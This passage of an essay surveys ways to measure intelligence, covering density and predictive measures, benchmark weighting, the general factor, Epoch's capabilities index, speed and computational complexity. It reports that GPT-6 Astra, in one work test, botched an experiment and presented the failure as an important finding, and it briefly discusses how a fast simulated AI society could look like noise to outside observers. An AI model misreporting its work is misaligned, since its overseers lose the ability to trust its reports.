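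But Block's table only has to handle conversations up to a fixed length, and it never fails within that limit. Choi answers that the table would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). This shows that nobody will ever build the table, but not that it would be unintelligent if it existed.

The disagreement may not matter much for machines that people can build. A system that does well on a huge variety of new questions almost certainly isn't looking up the answers, so its behaviour is good evidence about its structure. Choi's own practical test relies on this. The tester picks a problem too big for anyone to have stored the answer, and checks that each step follows from the one before by a short rule.

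Penalising storage also gives strange results for ordinary learners. A child who can already multiply by repeated addition and then memorises the times tables has more to store but can't work out any new products, so the child's density falls. Choi accepts this as a trade of density for speed.

Choi puts the description of a whole brain at about 10^14 bits, which makes its density for multiplying 100-digit numbers over 100 billion times lower than that of the 800-bit program. He replies that a system covering many domains will have low density in any one of them, and that what matters is whether density grows without limit. But both the brain and a program that can only add pass that test. Knowing is a yes-or-no property, like Turing universality, so we can't use it to rank one above the other.

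### Counting and copying

A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever also has a short description and endless outputs. The independence condition seems to exclude it, because each number follows from the one before. Choi uses this argument against pseudo-random generators, programs whose output looks random but follows from a fixed rule.

However, neighbouring products can also be predicted from each other. Anyone who knows 756 × 90 can get 756 × 91 by adding 756. Choi still counts the multiplication program's outputs as independent because, for products of unrelated numbers such as 756 × 91 and 8,238 × 16,385, knowing one barely helps to predict the other. By that standard, two large numbers from distant parts of the count are also independent. A better reason to exclude the counting program is that it takes no inputs, and the definition counts responses to different inputs.

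Programs that take an input and do nothing with it are harder to exclude. Rule 204 is the cellular automaton in which every cell keeps its state forever, so its output is always a copy of the starting row. The rule takes eight bits to write down. A row of 1,000 cells has 2^1,000 possible patterns, and most of them give no information about one another. Choi leaves scratch paper out of a system's description. If we treat the row as scratch paper, the density is 1,000/8, or 125. That is far higher than the multiplication program's density of 8 for 1,000-digit numbers, and it grows without limit as the row gets longer.

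Choi could reply that rule 204 can only copy. He concedes that a source of true randomness technically passes, and says that correctness must be used to judge whether its outputs are directed at anything. But correctness isn't in the formula, so someone has to specify the correct outputs, which is very close to choosing a goal.

Gamez found a similar weakness in the predictive measure. A system could create many variables that go up by 1 at every time step and predict them all perfectly. Compression would keep each variable's contribution to the score small, but the variables would raise the score in every environment. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little statistical connection with the environment. This would probably solve the problem, though checking every possible connection could take too much computation to be practical.

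### The level of description

A brain's score on either measure depends on the level at which we describe it. If we counted one bit for each of its roughly 10^25 molecules instead of 10^14 bits for its synapses, its intelligence density would fall by another factor of 100 billion. Even in an artificial network, storing each connection strength in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the density.

Choi compares this to physics, where quarks, nuclei and atoms are each the right units for different problems. He thinks the domain we are testing determines the right level, and that changing C by a constant factor never affects whether density grows without limit. This defends the yes-or-no test well, but not the density value. Physicists can relate their levels, for example by deriving the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has a similar rule for relating intelligence density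 across levels.

The predictive measure needs even more choices. Gamez notes that we could describe a brain by its neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves or even blood. We would then have to decide which states are predictions, which states they predict, and which to ignore. Trying every level and keeping the highest score, as Tononi proposed for integrated information, is impossible because there are effectively infinitely many levels. Gamez thinks an estimate from a reasonable choice may often be good enough. That may be true of a maze agent, whose programmer labelled the variables, but a reasonable choice is harder to make for a flatworm, whose signals have no labels.

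### A predictor that never acts

Chen objects that if intelligence were only prediction, a weather forecasting system would be intelligent, and two people who foresaw rain would be equally intelligent even if only one took an umbrella.

Gamez would accept some of this. Machine learning systems can already predict better than humans in their own areas, but they score low in the many environments they have no information about, and a weather system would too. Kate Allatt's case also supports separating intelligence from action, because she was no less intelligent before people noticed that she could communicate by blinking.

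A harder case is a predictor that could act, and could say what would follow from any action someone suggested, but never thought of anything to do itself. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. A student who finds ten solutions to a problem is more likely to hit on an elegant one than a student who finds only one or two. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this ability. The maze agent's score, for example, doesn't depend on whether the agent ever collects a reward.

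But adding benefits means adding goals again. Chen says that an animal licking its wound is behaving intelligently to an observer who believes licking helps wounds heal, but not to one who believes it causes infection. Chen defends this by arguing that the everyday idea of intelligence is partly subjective. That may be so, but two observers could then give the same animal different scores.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* includes action in its measure of prediction without relying on rewards. It measures the fraction of the total uncertainty in a loop of observations, actions and outcomes that becomes shared predictability. For example, a lamp that alternates between on and off at every tick of a clock has one bit of uncertainty in its current state and one in its next state. Each state determines the other, so they share one bit and the score is 1/2, the maximum for an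 ordinary physical system without an agent. If the lamp instead changes only when someone presses a switch, which they do half the time, the current state and the action together still predict the next state perfectly. But the action adds another bit of uncertainty, so the score falls to 1/3. The paper attributes this drop to agency and defines intelligence separately, so a higher score doesn't imply greater intelligence.

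## Combining many abilities into one number

Most of the measures described so far are formulas designed to fit an idea of what intelligence is. Psychologists and AI companies more often give many different tests and combine the results into one score. This lets them avoid defining intelligence first, but they must decide how much each test counts.

### How weights decide a ranking

Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists the scores of several AI models in November 2026, including these:

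| | Fixing software | Business workflows | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% | 64.8% |

(Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* credits the 74.6% to Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

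Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra on all three tests, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Gemini 4 Carbon's rank depends on the weights, because it is the best at business workflows and the worst at the other two tests. If those two tests share the remaining weight equally, Gemini comes last when business workflows count for less than 23% of the total, second between 23% and 79%, and first above 79%.

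Equal weights would put Gemini second, but they aren't neutral, because adding another business workflow test would have the same effect as giving the existing one more weight. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how much the choice of tests can matter. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Four days later the company added some tests and dropped one that had become too easy, which left Fable ahead 57 to 55. Three days after that it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53.

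A ranking is safe from such changes only if one system is at least as good as the other at everything. If each result were a coin toss, one or the other of two systems would win all three tests a quarter of the time, but all ten tests only once in 512 times. Yet the new Claude model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on all ten tests in Journal du Net's list. A company can choose tests that make its new model look good, but winning all ten also suggests that a model better at one thing tends to be better at others.

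### The general factor

People show the same tendency. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject usually did well in others, and psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all tests of mental ability. The general factor, or *g*, summarises these correlations. It is roughly the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. If there are k tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the share of the variance it captures is

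(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ten tests with correlations of 0.4 give 46%, which is typical of the results for people.

The general factor describes how the members of a population differ, so a single mind doesn't have one. If everyone in a population were equally able and their scores differed only through random error, scores on different tests wouldn't correlate and the factor would disappear, even though these people could still read, remember and reason as well as anyone else.

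A strong general factor doesn't prove that minds contain one general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could come from many small, unrelated skills. If people have 100 such skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25. Their correlation will be about 0.5, so a general factor will appear even though none of the skills is general.

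### Evidence from animals and AI models

The evidence for a general factor in animals is mixed. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a single factor that explained 38% of the variance. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and found two factors, one of them for spatial problems. In 2020 Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies. The average correlation was 0.185, which they considered fairly weak support for general intelligence.

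The mouse result and the low average differ less than they seem to. By the formula above, one factor would explain 20% of the variance in five tasks even if the tasks were unrelated, and explaining 38% requires an average correlation of only a little over 0.2.

The factor looks much stronger in AI models. In 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 language models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a general factor that explained 85% of the variance. That year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models on 27 tasks and thought three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

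Some of the 85% probably comes from the mix of models on the leaderboards. Many were variants of one another, and they ranged from small to very large. A school that tested pupils aged 5 to 15 on reading, throwing and arithmetic would also find a strong general factor, mostly because older pupils do better at all three. But Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

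When tests correlate this strongly, most reasonable weightings rank language models in much the same order, which is a good argument for giving the models a single score. The argument doesn't extend to comparing them with flatworms, because nobody has given both the same set of tasks, so there are no correlations to summarise.

### The case for profiles

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term universal psychometrics for measuring the abilities of any system, whether a person, an animal, a machine or a group of them. When psychologists test humans, they can define a hard question as one that few people answer correctly. This doesn't work for a population that includes machines, because engineers can build machines with almost any profile of abilities. If they added a thousand chess programs to the population, a general factor would mostly reflect skill at chess. Hernández-Orallo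 therefore wants to define a task's difficulty by properties of the task itself, such as how much computation it takes to find a solution.

He also co-wrote a more practical proposal, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper rates AI models separately on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, using the world's population as the reference for each. It argues against using a population of AI models as the reference because that population changes too quickly.

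The level of a question is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a base that can differ between abilities. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The researchers took questions from school exams and other public tests with human results, then had a language model estimate how the whole world would do, based on who had taken the test and how well they did.

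To check the method, the language model was given one group's results and used them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the billions of people who have never taken such a test.

The profiles show that, compared with people, current AI models do better on knowledge than on the other abilities. A single score would hide this difference.

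Romero and colleagues describe their levels as ratio scales. Ratios between levels do stay the same if the base changes, but they compare rarity, not ability. For example, if men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, one man in a hundred is taller than about 191 centimetres and one in ten thousand is taller than about 201. With a base of 10, those heights are at levels 2 and 4, so the level doubles while height rises by only 5%. The scale also ends at about level 10, the level of a question that only one living person could answer, so a question that nobody could answer has no level.

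Romero and colleagues liken their approach to horsepower, which James Watt's customers could use to compare an engine with the horses it would replace. The comparison is good, but horsepower is now a fixed number of watts, so it doesn't change when breeders produce stronger horses. An AI model's level, however, would fall if schools improved around the world, even if the model stayed the same.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) treats intelligence as a "multidimensional space of competencies", drawing on the work of the biologist Michael Levin. Its profiles cover traits such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it into a false belief. One model might give more correct answers than another but also give in more easily to a confident user who is wrong. An average could hide this difference, which would matter to a hospital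 choosing between the two.

With profiles, the hospital still has to weight the abilities to pick a model, but it can choose weights that suit its own needs. Profiles are less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving overall. If a model's reasoning improves and its resistance to false claims gets worse, its profile shows both changes but not whether the model has become more intelligent.

### Epoch's capabilities index

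According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the research group combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on all of them and older benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the index gets around this with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

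1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

The method can link benchmarks that no single model has taken. For example, if every slope is 0.1, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it 10 points below. If an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one, the medium one is 20 points harder. If a new model scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one, the hard one is another 20 points harder. The new model is therefore 20 points more capable than the old one, and the hard benchmark is 40 points harder than the easy one, although neither model took both.

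Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Both numbers are arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5. Differences between scores are easier to interpret, but they also depend on the formula. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

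The index makes testable predictions. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* reports that scores from this method correlate with METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people.

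Statistical methods can't remove the choice of weights, however. A benchmark gets a steep slope, and so more influence, if its results closely follow the ability that the other benchmarks share. If Epoch added 20 mathematics benchmarks, that shared ability would become more mathematical. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch seems aware of the problem, as one of its staff mentioned plans to let users choose their own benchmarks in a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

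### A tie on the index and a gap at work

In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

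We can convert the gap into index points if we assume that Epoch's tasks behave like a benchmark. Moving from 65% to 82% then takes about 11 points if the slope is as shallow as WeirdML's, or about 4 if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart, so a gap of 4 to 11 points is large for two models that are supposed to be equally capable.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, in which graders checked each piece of work against a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task in the test. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the average doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed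 them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models.

The choice of tasks affects the average here too. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what AI can't do yet, but it lowers the average of any model that has mastered the task.

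The November gap may exist because most benchmarks use questions whose answers are easy to check, while Epoch's work often requires judgement. In October, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. Two models with similar scores on clearly defined tasks could have very different scores on open-ended ones.

But other tests of professional work favour GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, which also consists of assignments with several steps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* puts it substantially ahead of Fable 5.2 on another test, GDPx. So the models may be about equal on average, as the index indicates, but the index may still be a poor guide to which one Epoch should use.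 The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and so few tasks from one organisation can't show which model is better at work in general.

### Adding a flatworm

A flatworm would score zero on all 41 of Epoch's benchmarks. Those scores would show that the worm's capability is far below the benchmarks' difficulty, but not how far, because the formula predicts scores of almost exactly zero for both a capability of 0 and a capability of −5,000. Epoch avoids this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The human-calibrated scales couldn't place the worm either, since their lowest level is for questions that nearly everyone can answer.

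To give the worm a number, researchers would need a chain of shared tasks. Worms and fish might both find food in a dish, fish and monkeys might both learn which of two shapes hides a reward, and monkeys, children and AI models might all take the same memory test. Each pair would need several tasks on which neither always succeeds or always fails. This is hard to achieve even for AI models. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index with many private benchmarks, but hugobowne reports in *Epoch AI* that its scores aren't comparable to the public ones because the two datasets overlap too little.

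The tasks would also have to get harder in roughly the same order for every organism and machine. Epoch's formula gives every benchmark a positive slope, so a more capable system should do better on all of them. A flatworm can follow a faint chemical trail through water, and might well do it better than an AI agent steering a small swimming robot, but the agent would easily beat the worm at arithmetic. If each gets a single capability score, no pair of scores can predict both results, so the program that fits the index would have to treat one result as noise.

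This already happens when researchers add people to the index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, and replaces the single capability with four. Four capabilities would probably describe the worm better than one, but they don't give a single ranking.

A simulated creature is easier to include if it has senses and can act. An AI agent could control one of Albantakis and Tononi's animats, using only the readings from its two sensors, and try to catch the same falling blocks. The animat and the agent would then have scores on the same task, and researchers could build more tasks of this kind. They couldn't score a glider in the Game of Life this way, because it has no actions to choose between.

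## Speed and intelligence

When an AI agent controls an animat that catches falling blocks, the simulation can pause after every move until the agent has chosen the next one. Without these pauses, a slow agent would miss some blocks that a faster copy would catch. Both copies would make the same choices given enough time, so it isn't obvious whether the faster one is more intelligent or only quicker. The answer affects forecasts, because people often predict intelligence from computing power, which is much easier to measure.

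### A simulated society on faster computers

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world, perhaps copies of human minds living in something like the online world Second Life. He called these programs insiders and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders. He asked what would happen if the society got more and more computing power. The answer depends on how the extra power is used.

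Suppose it speeds up everything in the simulation equally, so that a simulated day takes one hour of our time. The insiders think 24 times as fast, but the sun also crosses their sky 24 times as fast, so they notice nothing. If they had a window onto our world, we would seem to have slowed down. Outsiders would see 24 days' worth of inventions every day. But the insiders make the same decisions as before, so their intelligence hasn't risen, and Legg and Hutter's formula would give them the same score. This would be true even if the speed doubled after every year the insiders lived through. Their first year would take 12 months of our time, the next six months, the next three, and their endless future would fit into two of our years. (Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this.)

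If only the insiders speed up, their world seems to slow down. They have longer to think about each thing they see, but they learn less between thoughts. Outsiders would see them make faster decisions, and probably better ones. Hutter counts this as a gain in intelligence, though there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. For example, a detective with 24 times as long to think about three clues might spot a connection between them, but wouldn't gain any new clues by thinking.

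Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the insiders, to whom the world now seems faster. This can help them. Someone who spends most of the day waiting for colleagues to reply would make better decisions if the replies came sooner. Outsiders would see decisions based on more information but less thought. The insiders' ability to reason hasn't changed, and whether their decisions improve depends on whether they lacked information or time.

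The extra power could also go into adding insiders without speeding any of them up. No individual would become more intelligent, but outsiders would see the society invent things faster. The society might also be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. Hutter doubts that adding individuals would keep making the society more intelligent indefinitely, because he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality.

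OpenAI has tried something similar. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes how it put 10,000 AI agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, while its researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another. A few weeks later OpenAI released 372 more mathematical results. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that these came from a single newer model, which used about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem. Because the problems were different, we can't say how many of the older agents the newer model was equivalent to, but running many agents is clearly not the only way to get such results.

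### What outsiders could see

Hutter argues that a fast enough society might look like noise from the outside. At first, outsiders could record it and watch the recording in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched. If humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, which Hutter doubts, the outsiders would understand what they saw. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record the society, and they could measure only broad averages, such as how much heat the computers gave off.

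Even a perfect recording might not help, because the insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory, and perfectly compressed data looks random. Suppose their language has four words, which come in random order and make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of everything they write. If they store the words as 00, 01, 10 and 11, about 69% of the digits in their files are 0s, and an outsider would soon notice the pattern. A better code is 0, 10, 110 and 111, which takes 1.75 digits per word on average instead of 2. With this code, half the digits are 0s, and knowing the earlier digits doesn't help anyone guess the next one. In general, any pattern that helps an outsider predict the next digit could also help the insiders shorten the file, so a file that can't get any shorter has no such patterns left.

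This argument applies better to stored files than to a whole society. Insiders would have to decompress their data to use it, and they would probably add some repetition to protect it from errors. A society that kept turning more matter into computers would also be hard to mistake for noise, because outsiders would be competing with it for resources.

Still, the argument is a problem for any measure that relies on an outside observer. On Zenil's programmability test, a highly intelligent society whose behaviour looked random whatever the input would score about the same as a rock. Human judges would have similar trouble, because they can't tell whether an answer is profound or nonsense if they can't follow it.

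Checking a result can be much easier than following the reasoning behind it. Some of OpenAI's 372 results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson writes that almost no human understood any of the proofs when they came out. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on one of the problems since about 2009, described part of its proof as "some alien craziness". Outsiders could still confirm that the model had solved the problem. They can therefore measure success on tasks with checkable answers, as long as the insiders send the answers out.

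They would also have to choose whether to measure time by our clock or the simulation's. When the whole simulation speeds up, the insiders prove more theorems per year of our time but the same number per year of theirs.

### More thinking per decision

Hutter's cases don't show that speed is irrelevant to intelligence. He doubts that intelligence could explode on a fixed amount of computing power, even if the insiders kept improving their algorithms. Many AI programs also make better decisions the longer they run.

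A chess program considers its own possible moves, then the replies to each, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. A computer 1,225 times as fast can look two moves further in the same time, and will usually play better. But in tic-tac-toe there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. Any modern computer can search them all almost immediately, so a faster one won't play better.

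Language models can also use extra time. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a machine that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time. With enough reasoning, a small model sometimes beats a larger one.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several reasoning settings on 820 problems that require combining fairly ordinary knowledge. In one, a letter dated 1955 has a ZIP code, and the test-taker has to realise that ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963. *GIM* estimated each model's ability with a method much like the one behind Epoch's index. For several models, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised estimated ability by 0.6 to 0.9 points. On a typical problem that a model would otherwise get right half the time, that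 could mean getting it right 65% to 71% of the time. The gain was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring families of leading models, although each extra token helped less than the one before.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how accuracy changes as reasoning gets longer. They gave R1-32B, an open model from DeepSeek, 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. If the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and cut it off when its reasoning reached the length limit.

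| Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

On another set of problems, which had difficulty ratings, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and about 8,000 for the hardest.

The evidence that accuracy levels off is fairly good, but the evidence that too much thinking lowers accuracy is weaker. The drop at the end of the table is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. This seems inconsistent with their own table, where accuracy keeps rising until 12,000 tokens.

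Although Legg and Hutter's formula ignores speed itself, extra reasoning raises intelligence by their definition too, because it changes which answers the model gives.

### The fast-thinking dog

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. Its example, adapted from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is a dog that would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Walsh grants that faster computers have helped AI by letting programs learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience, and he doubts that more speed can replace that experience.

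In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. He also thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up. He regards Walsh's argument as speculation until researchers can experiment on an accurately simulated dog.

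Yampolskiy is partly right about IQ tests. Suppose a test has 40 questions, and a person who could answer 30 of them with unlimited time answers only 20 before time runs out. Thinking faster can raise that person's score to at most 30, and it can't help someone who couldn't answer any of the questions even with unlimited time.

Speeding up the dog would not fit thousands of years of training into its lifetime unless the trainer and the chessboard were sped up too. If only the dog sped up, its trainer would seem to move in extreme slow motion, and the dog would get no more lessons per year than before. If all three sped up, the dog might improve, but because of the extra lessons rather than the speed itself.

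The comparison with the 286 assumes what Walsh doubts. Given enough memory and time, a slow processor can run a speech-recognition program and produce the right words, but nobody has shown that a dog's brain would produce good chess moves if it had more time. Hutter similarly says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

A dog that thinks faster is a good counterexample to the idea that speed is enough for intelligence, but a poor guide to what more computing power does for AI. Engineers use much of that power to train new models, and a model trained with ten times as much computation can end up as a different program, more like a different animal than a faster dog.

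### What computational complexity rules out

Walsh also argues that some problems get harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing power hardly helps. A standard example is 3-SAT, where the task is to find out whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A or B or not C". With n variables there are 2^n choices, so a computer that tries them all has to be twice as fast to handle one more variable in the same time. A computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more variables.

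Methods faster than trying every choice have long existed, but researchers assumed that their running time must still grow exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes this assumption precise by stating that, for some fixed number ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its AI that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean has verified a slightly weaker version, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic also published a refutation. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, so the exponent grows a little more slowly than n.

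P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, remains open. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than that.

The refutation does little to weaken Walsh's argument. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the limits researchers had derived from the hypothesis survive almost unchanged under an older, weaker hypothesis, which allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than n but not as slowly as n^0.99. The new algorithms are also useless in practice so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) considers counting all the solutions when there are as many conditions as variables. Even with the paper's improvements, Anthropic's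 algorithm would beat the best existing methods only on problems with at least about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

More importantly, these limits apply to the worst cases, which AI systems may rarely need to solve. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which is at least as hard as 3-SAT in general. Yet computers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The essay quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving such problems in general, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

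Walsh accepts that much of AI relies on rules of thumb, but says these have limits too. One of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, supports him. The conjecture implies that for many problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly closer to the best one than a standard method guarantees is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. But this is also a limit on the worst cases, and it applies to humans as much as to machines. Complexity gives us good reason to think speed can't solve everything, but no reason to think it stops helping near the human level.

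### When computing power can stand in for intelligence

Suppose two chips run R1-32B, one at 100 tokens per second and the other at 400. With a limit of 20 seconds per AIME problem, the slower chip can produce 2,000 tokens and the faster one 8,000. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, they would score 37.8% and 53.8%, so in this case the chip with more computing power gives more intelligent answers.

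With a two-minute limit, the slower chip can reach 12,000 tokens, where the model did best, so the faster chip's advantage probably disappears. On the easiest problems, it would disappear even with a 20-second limit. A program that looked up its answers in a table would be no more accurate on the faster chip, whatever the limit.

Computing power can therefore stand in for intelligence only if we specify the algorithm, the task and the time limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes similar conditions in its definition of a scaling curve, which relates a method's performance on a given set of tasks to its computing budget. The paper notes that the curve doesn't have to rise. The same conditions apply to estimates of the brain's computing power, which assume the right software.

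Even when more computing power improves answers, the improvement may not be proportional. In the example with a 20-second limit, the faster chip is four times as fast as the slower one but scores only 1.4 times as high.

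## How the choice of scale changes the shape of growth

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, they could still disagree about how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company releases a new system each year, and the first three succeed on 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the same set of office tasks. We can report the results in several ways:

| | First | Second | Third |
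|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Tasks per failure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Base-10 logarithm of tasks per failure | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Progress is levelling off when measured in percentages, because the second system gained nine points and the third less than one. It is exponential when measured in tasks per failure, which grow tenfold a year, and the logarithm of that number rises in a straight line. We can calculate any row of the table from any other, so more testing would not show which one gives the true shape of progress.

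The best row to use depends on what we want to know. A manager who checks every result gains little from using the third system instead of the second. But the difference matters a lot to someone who wants to leave the system unsupervised, because the second would complete 500 tasks without a failure less than 1% of the time, and the third about 61% of the time.

The choice of scale can also change which of two abilities is improving faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. In percentage points, the agents improved slightly more on the shorter tasks. But their success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 on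 the longer ones. The failure rate fell by 30% on the shorter tasks and 25% on the longer ones, so by that measure the agents again improved more on the shorter tasks.

Claims about acceleration are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the margin of error as 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses Epoch's capabilities index, so it treats every point as an equal step. If the index rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next, progress on the index is twice as fast in the second year. But if capability really doubled with every 10 points, it would go from 1 to 2 to 8, and the second year's gain would be six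 times the first.

### Chess ratings

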